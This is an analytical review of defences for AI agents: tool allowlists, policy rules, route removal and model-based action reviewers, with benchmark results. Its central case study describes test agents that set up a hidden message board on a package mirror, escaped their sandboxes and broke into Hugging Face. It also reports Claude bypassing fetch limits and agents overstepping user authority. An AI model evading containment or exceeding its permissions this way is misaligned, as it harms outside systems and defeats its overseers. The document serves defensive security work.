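ToolGuardian's second stage checks each use of a tool against the current task. For instance, a database tool and a GitHub client might each pass vetting, but the second stage can stop records from passing from one to the other. It handled all 20 test scenarios correctly, though Ravindran and Deochake note that they designed the scenarios and the rules together. They do not report a comparison with a plain tool filter or the number of tasks completed.

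Vetting also applies only to the version that someone vetted. Anthropic warns that the operator of a remote tool can change it at any time after approval, whereas a company can inspect a tool installed on its own machine and pin the version.

### Finer rules against a list of names

AgentDojo includes a simple defence called a tool filter. At the start of each task, the model selects the tools it will need, and the filter hides the rest. This creates a new allowlist of tool names for every task, which is tighter than the standing list most companies would write. The filter is a useful baseline, and three of the studies compared their rules with it.

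| Study and model | Defence | Successful attacks | Tasks completed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Qwen3-max | None | 21.2% | 66.3% |
| | Tool filter | 1.5% | 48.3% |
| | ToolFence | 0% | 64.3% |
| Costa and colleagues, GPT-4o | None | 152 attacks | 84% |
| | Tool filter | 20 attacks | Not reported |
| | FIDES | 0 attacks | 50% |
| Palumbo and colleagues, GPT-4o | Reminder of the user's request | 14.1% | 83.7% |
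| | Reminder and tool filter | 3.1% | 73.4% |
| | Reminder and FIDES's rules in FORGE | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| | Reminder and FORGE's own rules | 0.9% | 62.5% |

(The completion figures for Costa and colleagues are averages over AgentDojo's four environments. Their attack counts leave out cases that they judged AgentDojo to have scored wrongly, including three against FIDES.)

In every comparison, finer rules let through fewer attacks than the filter. The advantage is larger than the last two rows show, because AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even when FORGE blocks the harmful call. If those attacks count as failures, FORGE's own rules let through 0.2%. The remaining successful attacks were in the text of the agent's final answer, which FORGE did not check.

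The studies differ on how much this protection reduces task completion. ToolFence completed far more tasks than the filter in the test by Li and colleagues. In the test by Palumbo and colleagues, the filter completed more than either set of finer rules, and it kept its lead under attack (69.5% against 63.8% for FORGE's own rules). The two tests used different models, and Li and colleagues had to change how the filter started its conversation because their software rejected the original format. Either difference could explain why their filter did so badly. The claim that finer rules reduce task completion less than a list of names does therefore rests on one study.

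FORGE's own rules for AgentDojo check both whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source, so they can permit an action even after the agent has read untrusted text. This is probably why the agent completed nearly twice as many tasks under them as under FIDES's rules. Palumbo and colleagues also ran FIDES's rules on AgentDojo's built-in agent instead of on the planner that Costa and colleagues designed for them, which may help explain the 33%.

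The zeros in the table may overstate the protection a company would get, because Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in AgentDojo used it, and a company doesn't know in advance which fields its attackers will use. Attacks that unfold over many steps are also harder to stop. On AgentLAB, where attackers refined their planted text in advance and spread it over several records, 29.4% of attacks on Qwen3-max succeeded with ToolFence, compared with 40.4% with the tool filter and 76.3% with no defence. ToolFence also let through fewer attacks than the filter on Agent Security Bench (4.2% versus 15.2%) and on MCPTox, which hides attacks in tool descriptions (6.1% versus 10.1%).

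The completion figures may be too pessimistic, because GPT-4o is an old model by late 2026. Costa and colleagues found that o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, made better use of hidden text. With the rules switched off, FIDES completed 24 percentage points fewer tasks than an ordinary agent when both used GPT-4o, but only 6 points fewer when both used o1.

Even so, on the FORGE figures, a company would give up about one task in nine to reduce successful attacks from 3.1% to 0.9%. That is probably worthwhile for an agent that makes payments, because so many attacks on it only need to change the recipient. For an agent that summarises internal documents, the filter may be the better choice.

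### Who writes the finer rules

A list of tool names is short enough to write by hand. Rules about recipients, sources and labels are much longer, and somebody has to get them right. Ravindran and Deochake found that running their rules took almost no time, and that the real work was in writing them, defining exceptions and checking the results. They also warn that a deterministic system applies a wrong rule as reliably as a right one. Keeping rules up to date takes further work.

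Several studies have measured how well models write access rules. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) found that models often drop a condition. For instance, a requirement about "the assigned nurse" may become a rule that admits every nurse. The necessary condition was missing from 60% of the policies that should have depended on who owned a resource, and from 44% of those that should have depended on the resource's status.

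Saltzer and Schroeder feared mistakes of this kind, which go unnoticed in normal use.

Models write access policies much more accurately when a program checks their work. In *AutoCedar* (2026), a model wrote 200 policies in Cedar, a language for access rules. The share that matched the reference version rose from 66% when the model wrote them directly to 89% when a checking program reported each error back to it, though 22 policies were still wrong. The checker needs a statement of what the policy should achieve, and AutoCedar relies on a reviewed one, so people still have to decide what they want even if they no longer write the code.

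People also make mistakes when they write policies. *RAISE* (2026) reports that even frontier models struggle to write a correct policy in one attempt, but that handwritten policies are also error-prone and often grant more access than intended. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), model-written policies for a medical benchmark covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded rules did. *AIR* (2026) found that safety rules written by GPT-5 worked well overall, but some were too closely tied to particular examples and others were too abstract, so people still needed to correct them.

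Li and colleagues have a model write ToolFence's rules before the agent reads anything untrusted, so that an attacker can't give the model instructions, though it can still make mistakes. Palumbo and colleagues have a model translate written requirements into FORGE's rules, then check that every requirement has a matching rule and vice versa. They guarantee only that FORGE will enforce the policy it has, not that the policy is correct.

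*ActGov* (2026) goes furthest towards removing the need to trust the model. The model may only propose rules, and a solver searches for any case where they would violate a fixed set of security requirements. The operator deploys the rules only if the solver finds no such case. This guarantees that the rules meet those requirements, but a person must first think of the requirements.

A model that makes the judgement still needs explicit rules. Ravindran and Deochake found that a model given the full policy judged all 20 scenarios correctly. With the same facts about the tools but without the explicit rules, it got 15 right, and most of its mistakes were refusals of legitimate work.

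### Work that nobody can specify in advance

Rules written beforehand can't cover some tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that security policies usually govern a fixed set of actions, such as the requests a program can make of an operating system. Agents have no such set, because they combine tools as they go and follow links to pages that nobody listed.

Costa and colleagues make this point more exact by calling a task data-independent if the same sequence of actions would complete it whatever the data contained. "Send my last three emails to a colleague" is data-independent. "Check my emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, put it in my calendar" is not, because the right action depends on what the emails say. By their count, data-dependent tasks make up 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, 10% of its travel tasks, 44% of its banking tasks and 43% of its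 Slack tasks. FIDES deliberately refused many of the banking tasks because they required the agent to follow instructions in a file, and an agent allowed to do that will also follow instructions from an attacker who can edit the file.

ToolFence has a reviewing model for such cases. On Agent Security Bench, a Llama agent under attack completed 44.3% of its tasks with the reviewer, 35.8% without it, and 40.1% with no defence at all. But an attacker can try to mislead the reviewer, because it is also a model. On AgentLAB, some attackers scattered their instructions so that a harmful step looked like a necessary part of the job, and the reviewer sometimes granted more than it should have.

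Palumbo and colleagues reject that trade-off. FORGE's policy stays fixed while the agent works, so it cannot adapt to a new kind of task, and no model can be pressured into widening it. They describe automatically writing trustworthy rules for each task as an open problem.

Fixed rules work much better where a business already knows what it allows. Palumbo and colleagues translated an airline's and a retailer's customer-service policies into FORGE's language and tested them with three models on the τ²-Bench benchmark. The finer rules raised the share of tasks completed correctly from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer, though one of the three models did slightly worse on the airline tasks. When FORGE blocked an improper cancellation, for example, it gave the agent the reason, and the agent could often correct itself.

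A software company that runs a coding agent can narrow its allowlist entries by restricting the package registry to downloads, the model provider to the company's own account, and the issue tracker to comments on one project. It cannot specify the correct reply to every future bug report, so it must either trust the agent's judgement or have a person read each reply before the agent posts it.

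## The case for removing routes instead of approving them

Restricting an allowlist entry to certain accounts, paths or values only works if the service at the other end behaves as its designers intended. Suppose the software company replaces the public package registry on its list with a package mirror, an internal service that fetches packages from the registry and stores them. The agent is allowed only to download packages from the mirror. If the agent finds a flaw in the mirror's software, it may be able to make the mirror fetch other things, or take it over. An agent that takes over the mirror can use every connection the mirror has, including the internet access that the company did not give the agent.

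People who take this possibility seriously would rather remove a route than approve it, and they want several independent barriers around any route that has to stay.

### An entry is also a running program

Abeles argues for removing routes instead of approving them in *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach*, which the software company GitLab published in August 2026. Abeles observes that people who write an allowlist usually judge each entry by the data that could leave through it. They forget that the entry is also a service with its own bugs and connections. An allowlist therefore gives an agent "the reach of any destination it can take over".

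Abeles accepts that this hardly matters for an ordinary build job, which runs the same steps every time. It matters for agents because they look for flaws and are getting better at finding and combining them. Hosted sandboxes and the automated systems that build and test software also run code behind a list of permitted destinations, so the problem extends beyond AI laboratories. Putting everything on a private network doesn't solve it, because the approved service is usually on that network too.

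Abeles recommends that companies block a package mirror's administrative functions, which programs that only download files never need, and let the mirror connect only to the registries it copies. They should also monitor its traffic, which is normally so uniform that anything unusual stands out. They should protect any internal service that untrusted code can reach as though it were exposed to the whole internet.

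A company can do all this and keep the mirror on its list. Abeles concludes only that companies should draw their lists more carefully, and InfoQ's *GitLab Warns That AI Agent Sandboxes Are Only as Secure as Their Network Access* notes that GitLab's own agent platform can check network requests against a list of approved domains. The case for removal goes further, because a company can repair only the flaws it knows about and an agent may find others. The agent can't exploit those flaws if it has no connection to the service.

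Lampson's rule of transitivity, which lets a confined program call only confined or trusted programs, supports a similar conclusion. Most companies trust their own package mirror because they run it. Under this rule, a mirror with an exploitable flaw doesn't deserve that trust, even if the people who run it are honest.

### OpenAI's package mirror

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes a series of controls, most of which looked reasonable when OpenAI chose them.

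The agents worked in sandboxes with tools such as a command shell and a package installer. OpenAI didn't want the sandboxes to contact public package registries, so it let them use a package mirror that it ran on its own systems, a commercial product called Artifactory. It expected this to reduce outside access and make installation more reliable.

The trouble began with tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that referred to files stored online. OpenAI hadn't intended the task to be impossible, but the agent had no internet access. It tried to reach the files through the mirror and failed. Four days later, another agent left a note on the mirror asking for a file it needed. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the mirror gradually became a message board.

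None of the agents had to break anything to leave messages. They used the shared credentials that OpenAI had given them for fetching packages. OpenAI had approved the mirror for that purpose, but the approval also covered messaging. Anthropic found the same fault in its own allowlist when it began to treat entries as capability grants.

The agents also began to find flaws. By May 26 they were reaching the internet through the mirror, partly by using what they had told each other on the message board. Around that time, an internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access. A month later, agents in a cybersecurity evaluation gained administrator control of the mirror.

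On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the evaluation and found that agents were using the mirror as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. Agents kept using the mirror heavily for another week, until it stopped working under the load on July 4.

This time the investigators recognised that agents had taken over the mirror, and OpenAI took it offline. It rebuilt the mirror, blocked the parts it knew were vulnerable, restricted the kinds of request agents could make and stopped giving the shared credentials to new workloads. The rebuilt mirror came online early on July 6. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the repair, agents were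 on the internet again. Later that day they were running a new message board on the rebuilt mirror.

On July 9, OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent's attempt to connect to the internet directly, as intended. The agent then used previously unknown flaws to get out through the mirror, which still had a connection.

The agents were looking for answers to the evaluation's tasks, and guessed that Hugging Face might have them. Between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of its production systems, ran code on 41 of the workers that process its datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by two of the evaluation organisation's staff and a Redwood Research contractor, also describes a hack lasting several days that the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. Hugging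 Face announced the break-in on July 16. After a further alert, OpenAI connected the break-in with its own agents on July 20 and disclosed the incident the next day.

Both the route and the response contributed to the break-in. If OpenAI had stopped the evaluation on June 27, the break-in would probably not have happened. But that depended on people understanding what they were seeing, and OpenAI admits that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't appreciate the significance of the messages even in early July.

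The failed repair is better evidence for removing routes, because by then OpenAI knew that agents had taken over the mirror. It fixed the flaws it had found and narrowed what agents could request, as both Abeles and the advocates of finer allowlist entries would advise. Agents still found another way through within two days. The repair had left a large program connected to both the sandboxes and the internet.

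Abeles' second recommendation, to let the mirror reach only a few registries, would have prevented the agents from using it to browse the web. However, agents had administrator control of the mirror for part of this period, so the limit would have had to be enforced somewhere they couldn't change it, such as a separate firewall.

### What OpenAI changed

On July 20, OpenAI initially denied the research sandboxes all outbound access. It blocked their access to the mirror and later removed the mirror from that environment. It also stopped the evaluation from running.

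A total ban would have prevented much legitimate research, so the longer-term plan is less strict. OpenAI is restricting outbound access to a small set of approved destinations, with tighter rules for high-risk work. The table lists the plan's main changes and the failures they address.

| What went wrong | What OpenAI is changing |
|---|---|
| The mirror could reach the internet although the sandboxes could not | High-risk work gets no internet access, either directly or through another service, apart from a cached service that some tasks need |
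| Agents got past the network rules by exploiting one service | The sandbox and the surrounding cluster each enforce network limits independently |
| Agents gained control of machines outside their sandboxes | High-risk code must run in a virtual machine |
| Agents with stolen credentials created internet-facing entry points in OpenAI's cloud | Technical controls stop a workload from changing its own network limits |
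| Staff let the evaluation continue after the June alert | After the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false |

The ban on indirect access is close to Lampson's rule, and it is much harder to enforce than a ban on direct access. A firewall can block the sandbox's own connections, but ruling out indirect routes requires knowing what every permitted service can reach, and what those services can reach in turn. OpenAI lists shared services, cloud infrastructure and private network links among the possible paths. It is isolating, restricting or replacing the services that high-risk work can still reach, and is developing tools that use its own models to search for paths it has missed.

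The alert rule applies default deny to staff decisions. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody had shown it was dangerous enough to stop. Under the new rule, staff must show that a serious alert is false before letting the activity continue.

### What makes two layers independent

OpenAI now holds that it should never assume any single control is fully robust. Each security goal needs several independent controls, so that agents have to defeat all of them at once.

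A simple calculation shows why independence matters. Let *p* be the probability that an agent gets past the first layer, and *q* the probability that it gets past the second, given that it got past the first. The probability that it gets out is *p* × *q*. Suppose *p* is 1 in 50. If the second layer is equally strong and has nothing in common with the first, *q* is also 1 in 50, and the agent's chance of getting out is 1 in 2,500. But if the agent gets past the first layer by taking over a mirror that both layers permit, *q* is 1, so the second layer adds nothing and the chance is still 1 in 50.

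A second firewall with the same entry for the mirror would not have helped OpenAI in July. One layer can compensate for a fault in another only where their permissions and weaknesses differ. So adding layers protects against a fault in one of them, but it is no substitute for removing a route they all allow.

Layers of defense may also fail together if agents can get a monitor's credentials by breaking into the system it monitors. When agents got into OpenAI's store of cloud secrets on July 19, the store contained credentials for the company's cybersecurity monitoring tool. OpenAI does not report that agents used them to interfere with the monitoring.

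Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to real systems during evaluations whose environments had been mistakenly connected to the internet, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. When that configuration was wrong, no other barrier kept the models off the internet.

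### Anthropic's retreat from the live internet

The first stage of Anthropic's rule changes, announced on August 31, covered cybersecurity evaluations. By default, these should now run in a hardened sandbox with no internet access. The sandbox may connect only to the model, and the keys for that connection should stay outside the sandbox. Anthropic also wants evaluators to verify this configuration before every evaluation and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test. That trial should have no internet access and ideally take place inside a second sandbox.

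When an evaluation needs the internet, Anthropic works with outside evaluators to determine whether the evaluators can reliably detect and halt a run that goes beyond its declared scope. They therefore need good monitoring before they get a route to the internet, whereas at OpenAI the route came before the monitoring.

The company has also set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default and retired older shared internal services. It began this wider effort in April, before any of the July disclosures. OpenAI's mirror was also a shared internal service. Many separate runs used it with the same credentials, so an agent in one run could help an agent in another.

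The second stage followed in October, after Anthropic had found less serious problems in other evaluations and in its own staff's use of Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds:

- Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
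- It worked around a restriction to get at data that required a token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in the tool it uses to fetch web pages.

Anthropic judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, although some involved the websites of US government agencies. In the last kind of case, Claude got past a limit on a tool it already had by using the link shorteners as anyone can, without having to take over anything.

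Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026) describes the cut as applying to all evaluations until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. That is broader than the August rule, which applied to cybersecurity tests and allowed exceptions.

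The UK's AI Security Institute used to give agents internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of one such test, and the institute no longer provides internet access by default.

Two developers and a government institute have all cut back internet access after something went wrong. This is some evidence that people with direct experience of the problem prefer removal. These cases don't show how well removal works, because the organizations changed several other things at the same time, including their monitoring.

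### How far the incident generalises

A company that runs an ordinary coding agent might reasonably object that its situation is nothing like OpenAI's. OpenAI had switched off safeguards to measure the models' capabilities. In early experiments after the incident, it found that running the models with the instructions and surrounding software of its commercial products could reduce their tendency to attack infrastructure during this evaluation by a factor of more than 100. It also found that its automatic review of risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

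A reduction of that size matters, but it makes attacks less likely without ruling them out. Suppose one unprotected run in ten would attack something out of bounds. A hundredfold reduction would leave one in a thousand, which a company with several thousand runs a day would see daily. The starting rate for ordinary office or coding work is probably far lower, because few tasks push an agent as hard as this evaluation did. Some of the agents were also allowed much more reasoning than OpenAI's customers can buy, and agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message board.

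The main model was also unusual, a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The message board and the hidden internet route were available during part of its training. OpenAI found that the model's probing of out-of-bounds infrastructure increased during one of the training runs that produced it, and that training sometimes rewarded such behaviour. The model may have learned to look for routes partly because this one was open. If so, developers have a reason to close such routes before training begins, but a company whose agent had no practice at finding them should expect less trouble.

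GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's commercial model at the time, also took part, again with reduced safeguards. One GPT-5.6 agent repeated an attack that the prototype had already carried out on a Hugging Face worker, but it failed to get further into the system. OpenAI says the prototype did most of the work of getting out through the mirror. So the incident doesn't show that a commercial agent with its normal safeguards would find unknown flaws in a well-maintained mirror.

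Relying on that for long would be unwise. OpenAI expects outside attackers to get comparable abilities, and an attacker who plants instructions in a bug report can supply the intention that a well-behaved agent lacks. In the first of the May episodes, the agent attacked a service while working on a spreadsheet, so the risk isn't limited to agents working on hacking tests.

Even supporters of removal keep some routes open. OpenAI still has a list of approved destinations, and Anthropic still permits the connection to the model. So their disagreement with defenders of allowlists is over how to decide what goes on the list. Defenders would ask whether the agent needs the service. OpenAI and Abeles now hold that the company must also ask what the agent could reach if it controlled the service, and keep the entry only if the company could accept that access.

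### Working without a route

Removing a route does not remove the agent's need for what the route provided. The agent with the spreadsheet task attacked the mirror because its task required the internet, which OpenAI had blocked. The cybersecurity evaluation had a similar flaw. Its 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An agent with an impossible task and one remaining connection has a strong reason to attack that connection. Anthropic therefore asks evaluators to confirm that a challenge is solvable before they run it.

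A company should therefore bring in what the agent needs before removing a route. The software company could do this for most of its coding agent's work. It can copy the repository into the sandbox, and it can install the packages and then disconnect the network, as OpenAI does by default in Codex cloud. If a fix turns out to need another package, the agent has to stop and report this, and someone has to add the package and restart the task.

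Stored copies of web pages can replace some browsing, and OpenAI now offers roughly this for high-risk work through its cached service. But a cache that passes on live requests is still a route to the internet. In May, agents in an unrelated workload used an earlier web cache to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay to other sites. OpenAI now allows live fetching only for other research work, case by case.

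A company can't remove the connection to the model provider unless it runs the model itself. The leak from Claude Cowork showed that an attacker can use even this connection if the proxy doesn't check whose account a request belongs to.

The issue tracker is harder to remove. The company can give the agent a copy of the bug report and let someone else post the reply, but if a program automatically posts whatever the agent writes, the route still exists with an extra step. The route is gone only if a person, or a program that the agent cannot influence, decides what to post.

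The same is true of files. InfoQ describes attacks on other coding agents in which the agent stayed inside its sandbox but changed files that trusted programs outside later used. The repaired code has to leave the sandbox for the software company to use it, and it will eventually run on machines with network connections, so somebody has to review it before then.

Removing routes therefore suits work that has a clear beginning and end, where a company can gather the inputs first and inspect the result afterwards. Fixing a known bug is often like this, and so are many tests of what a model can do. An agent that answers customers, buys things or looks after a running service has to affect the outside world while it works, so it can't do its job if the company removes the routes it needs.

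## The case for judging each action as it happens

An agent that issues refunds needs a refund tool on its allowlist. The list then permits every refund the agent tries to make, including those that nobody authorised. People who want to judge each action as it happens argue that a fixed list can't solve this, because whether a refund is proper usually depends on the circumstances.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a test made up of fifty scenarios, each of which puts one operation in four contexts, two lawful and two forbidden. For example, a refund might be lawful while a delegation is in force and forbidden after someone revokes it. An allowlist that checks only the operation either allows it in all four contexts or blocks it in all four, so it is wrong in two. Narrowing the entry to one amount and one recipient doesn't help, because those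 are also the same in all four contexts.

The judge can be a person, a model or a program that applies rules to the current facts. Jing and colleagues gave eight model-based reviewers the policy and the evidence for 160 test cases. Two reviewers judged every case correctly, but another allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations. A company that records its delegations in a form that software can read may not need a model, since an ordinary access-control program can check whether a delegation is still in force.

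### People as reviewers

Claude Code originally left the judgement to its user. It could read files freely but had to ask before changing a file, running a command or using the network. Users approved about 93% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's usage data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%.

These approval rates don't measure how often people were wrong to approve, since most prompts probably concerned safe, routine commands. Anthropic still sees them as a sign of approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts pay less attention to each one. But users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval.

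Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one permission prompt to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Fatigue can't fully explain these results, because even the early rate was very low. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, who may be more careful.

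A survey of developers, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), suggests that many do not closely review the actions they approve. Among respondents who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. Respondents who were more aware of the risks did not review actions more closely.

Fatigue also leads people to write worse lists. By June 2026, almost half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules permitted any program in a language such as Python, which is close to permitting everything.

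### Fewer questions for the reviewer

Anthropic's first remedy was a sandbox, a fixed boundary that denies network access by default. Claude can run commands inside it without asking, and permission prompts fell by 84%.

The 84% figure measures how many prompts a fixed limit can make unnecessary, not how many attacks the sandbox stopped. A user who would have seen 100 prompts now sees 16. If attention falls as prompts accumulate, as the experiment suggests, the user will also judge those 16 better. The reduction is therefore evidence for fixed boundaries, even if the hardest cases need judgement.

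### Models as reviewers

Anthropic's second remedy, auto mode, gives most of the remaining decisions to a model. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three tiers. Tools on a built-in safe list, such as those that read and search files, run without review, and so do edits inside the project. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier that reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The classifier clears most actions in a quick first pass and reasons about the rest in a second.

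The classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user approves it. For instance, if a user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", the agent is not allowed to delete branches from the shared server. Auto mode also suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, because such a rule would let the riskiest commands skip the review.

The 83% comes from a test on 52 real actions by agents at Anthropic. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user had authorised, which Anthropic calls overeager behaviour. The classifier missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the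 user had consented. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

A later version of auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands from the study with paid testers. The testers caught only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring approval from both auto mode and a tester would have raised the total to 943.

Evidence from real sessions also favors auto mode. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

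OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar feature in Codex, where a reviewing agent replaces the person who approves requests to cross the sandbox boundary. The limits on files and networks stay the same. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial examples of overeager behaviour.

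### How AgentBouncer decides

A tool call may not reveal what the tool will do. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) tested a tool that checked a proposed code change, as described, but also silently deleted a system password file. A reviewer that reads only tool calls has no reason to object. AgentBouncer instead judges system calls, the requests a running program makes to the operating system.

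1. When the agent calls a tool, AgentBouncer receives the user's task, the call and the agent's stated reason for it.
2. As the tool runs, the operating system pauses each system call that involves files, networks, or starting or stopping programs. A proxy intercepts web requests and decrypts them, so that AgentBouncer can see the full address and contents.
3. AgentBouncer puts each request into a common form that names the operation and its target, such as deleting a particular file.
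4. It looks for an earlier decision on the same request, then for a match in a preset list of 60 permissions, and then for an earlier approval that covers the whole folder or group of web addresses.
5. If it finds none of these, a model called the arbiter judges whether the request is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. The arbiter refuses anything unsafe. The less necessary a request appears, the surer the arbiter must be that it is safe.
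6. A permitted request goes ahead. A refused one fails with a permission error, which many tools can handle, and the agent receives an explanation. AgentBouncer remembers the arbiter's decision until the task ends.

Whether an agent is allowed to take an action can depend on its task. For example, it may be allowed to edit the command shell's start-up file if the task is to change where the shell looks for programs, but not if the task is to update a project's README.

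Joos and Pradel tested AgentBouncer on 340 attacks that took place while an agent fixed real software bugs. The attacks used planted instructions, malicious tools, malicious scripts and poisoned repositories.

| Defence | How it decides | Successful attacks | Bugs fixed when not under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Permits everything | 99.4% | 71.5% |
| AgentSpec | Handwritten rules about tool calls | 28.8% | 63.5% |
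| AgentSentinel | A model judges events after they occur | 33.8% | 76.5% |
| AgentBouncer | A preset list, then a model | 10.6% | 72.9% |
| AgentBouncer without its model | The preset list alone | 0% | 8.2% |

AgentBouncer stopped most attacks and left the agent about as useful as before, although the average task took 108 seconds instead of 60. Most of the 36 successful attacks were partial steps that didn't look clearly harmful, such as reading a file that might be sensitive.

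The last row unfairly makes fixed lists look useless for this work. Joos and Pradel wrote the preset list to suit any task, so it blocked changes to the repository, which any sensible list for a coding agent would permit. They accept that a fixed policy may be enough for tasks with a known pattern. Their argument is about open-ended work, where a list loose enough for every task would permit actions that are harmful in some.

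Even AgentBouncer settled 97% of its decisions with a preset list, and almost all the rest by reusing earlier decisions. The model made about eight of the 28,167 decisions in an average task. Joos and Pradel calculate that without the list and the reused decisions, the model would need more than 25 hours and about $13 per task, instead of about 25 seconds and less than half a cent.

### Judgements made afterwards

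AgentSentinel did worse than AgentBouncer partly because it acts late. When its model flags an event, AgentSentinel kills the process responsible, but in 24 of the attacks the full damage had already been done. To avoid this, Hempel and colleagues propose holding back a doubtful action until more evidence arrives, though this adds a delay.

OpenAI's evidence about review is retrospective. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 ran without the safeguards that OpenAI gives its customers. OpenAI later ran auto-review on records of some of their work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that auto-review would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions. OpenAI's technical report says auto-review flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested, but calls the experiments preliminary.

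OpenAI found that attacks on infrastructure fell more than 100-fold with its production setup, compared with the plainer instructions it uses in research. This means that the agent attempts fewer harmful actions, so a reviewer would have fewer to catch, but it doesn't measure the effect of review itself.

A replay can't show whether the agents would have given up or tried something else after a refusal, because no reviewer intervened in the recorded runs. Runs full of attacks also reveal little about how often a reviewer would interrupt ordinary work.

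OpenAI also reviewed the incident with hindsight, because it had first used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitors of the agents' written reasoning. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but hindsight may have improved that monitoring too. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, as OpenAI's June alert showed.

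### Seventeen misses in a hundred

The main objection to relying on judgement is that a reviewer that catches 83% of harmful attempts misses 17%, and repeated attempts make a miss more likely. If each attempt has the same independent chance of getting past the reviewer, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.83ⁿ, which is 61% for five attempts and 84% for ten. By contrast, a working allowlist blocks an unlisted address every time. Claude Code limits repetition by returning to manual approval after three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, but the person may then approve the action.

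The 83% may also be too optimistic for other kinds of work. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested three products on routine jobs such as restarting services and deleting old files. The reviewers approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. The Claude Code figure comes from only 24 actions, but it is still far above 17%.

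Much of the difference comes from what the requests left out. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files but didn't say that only the user's own files should go. The agent proposed deleting someone else's, and the reviewer approved. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned, so the reviewer could not have known them. Switching to a stronger model did not reliably help.

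Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request to state its scope. On the same actions, the miss rates fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with these sentences, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs. The sentences contained the rules that Yang and colleagues used for grading, so these results apply when a user states the limits completely, and contextual judgement still depends on someone writing those limits down.

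Defenders of review reply that lists and reviewers fail for different reasons, so a company can combine them. A list can't stop a harmful action that uses a permitted route, while a reviewer may misjudge the action or what the user wanted. Anthropic's phishing prompt could get past a reviewer that looks for departures from the user's wishes, but not past a strict egress list. The list would allow a reply containing private code on a permitted issue tracker, but a reviewer may notice the code.

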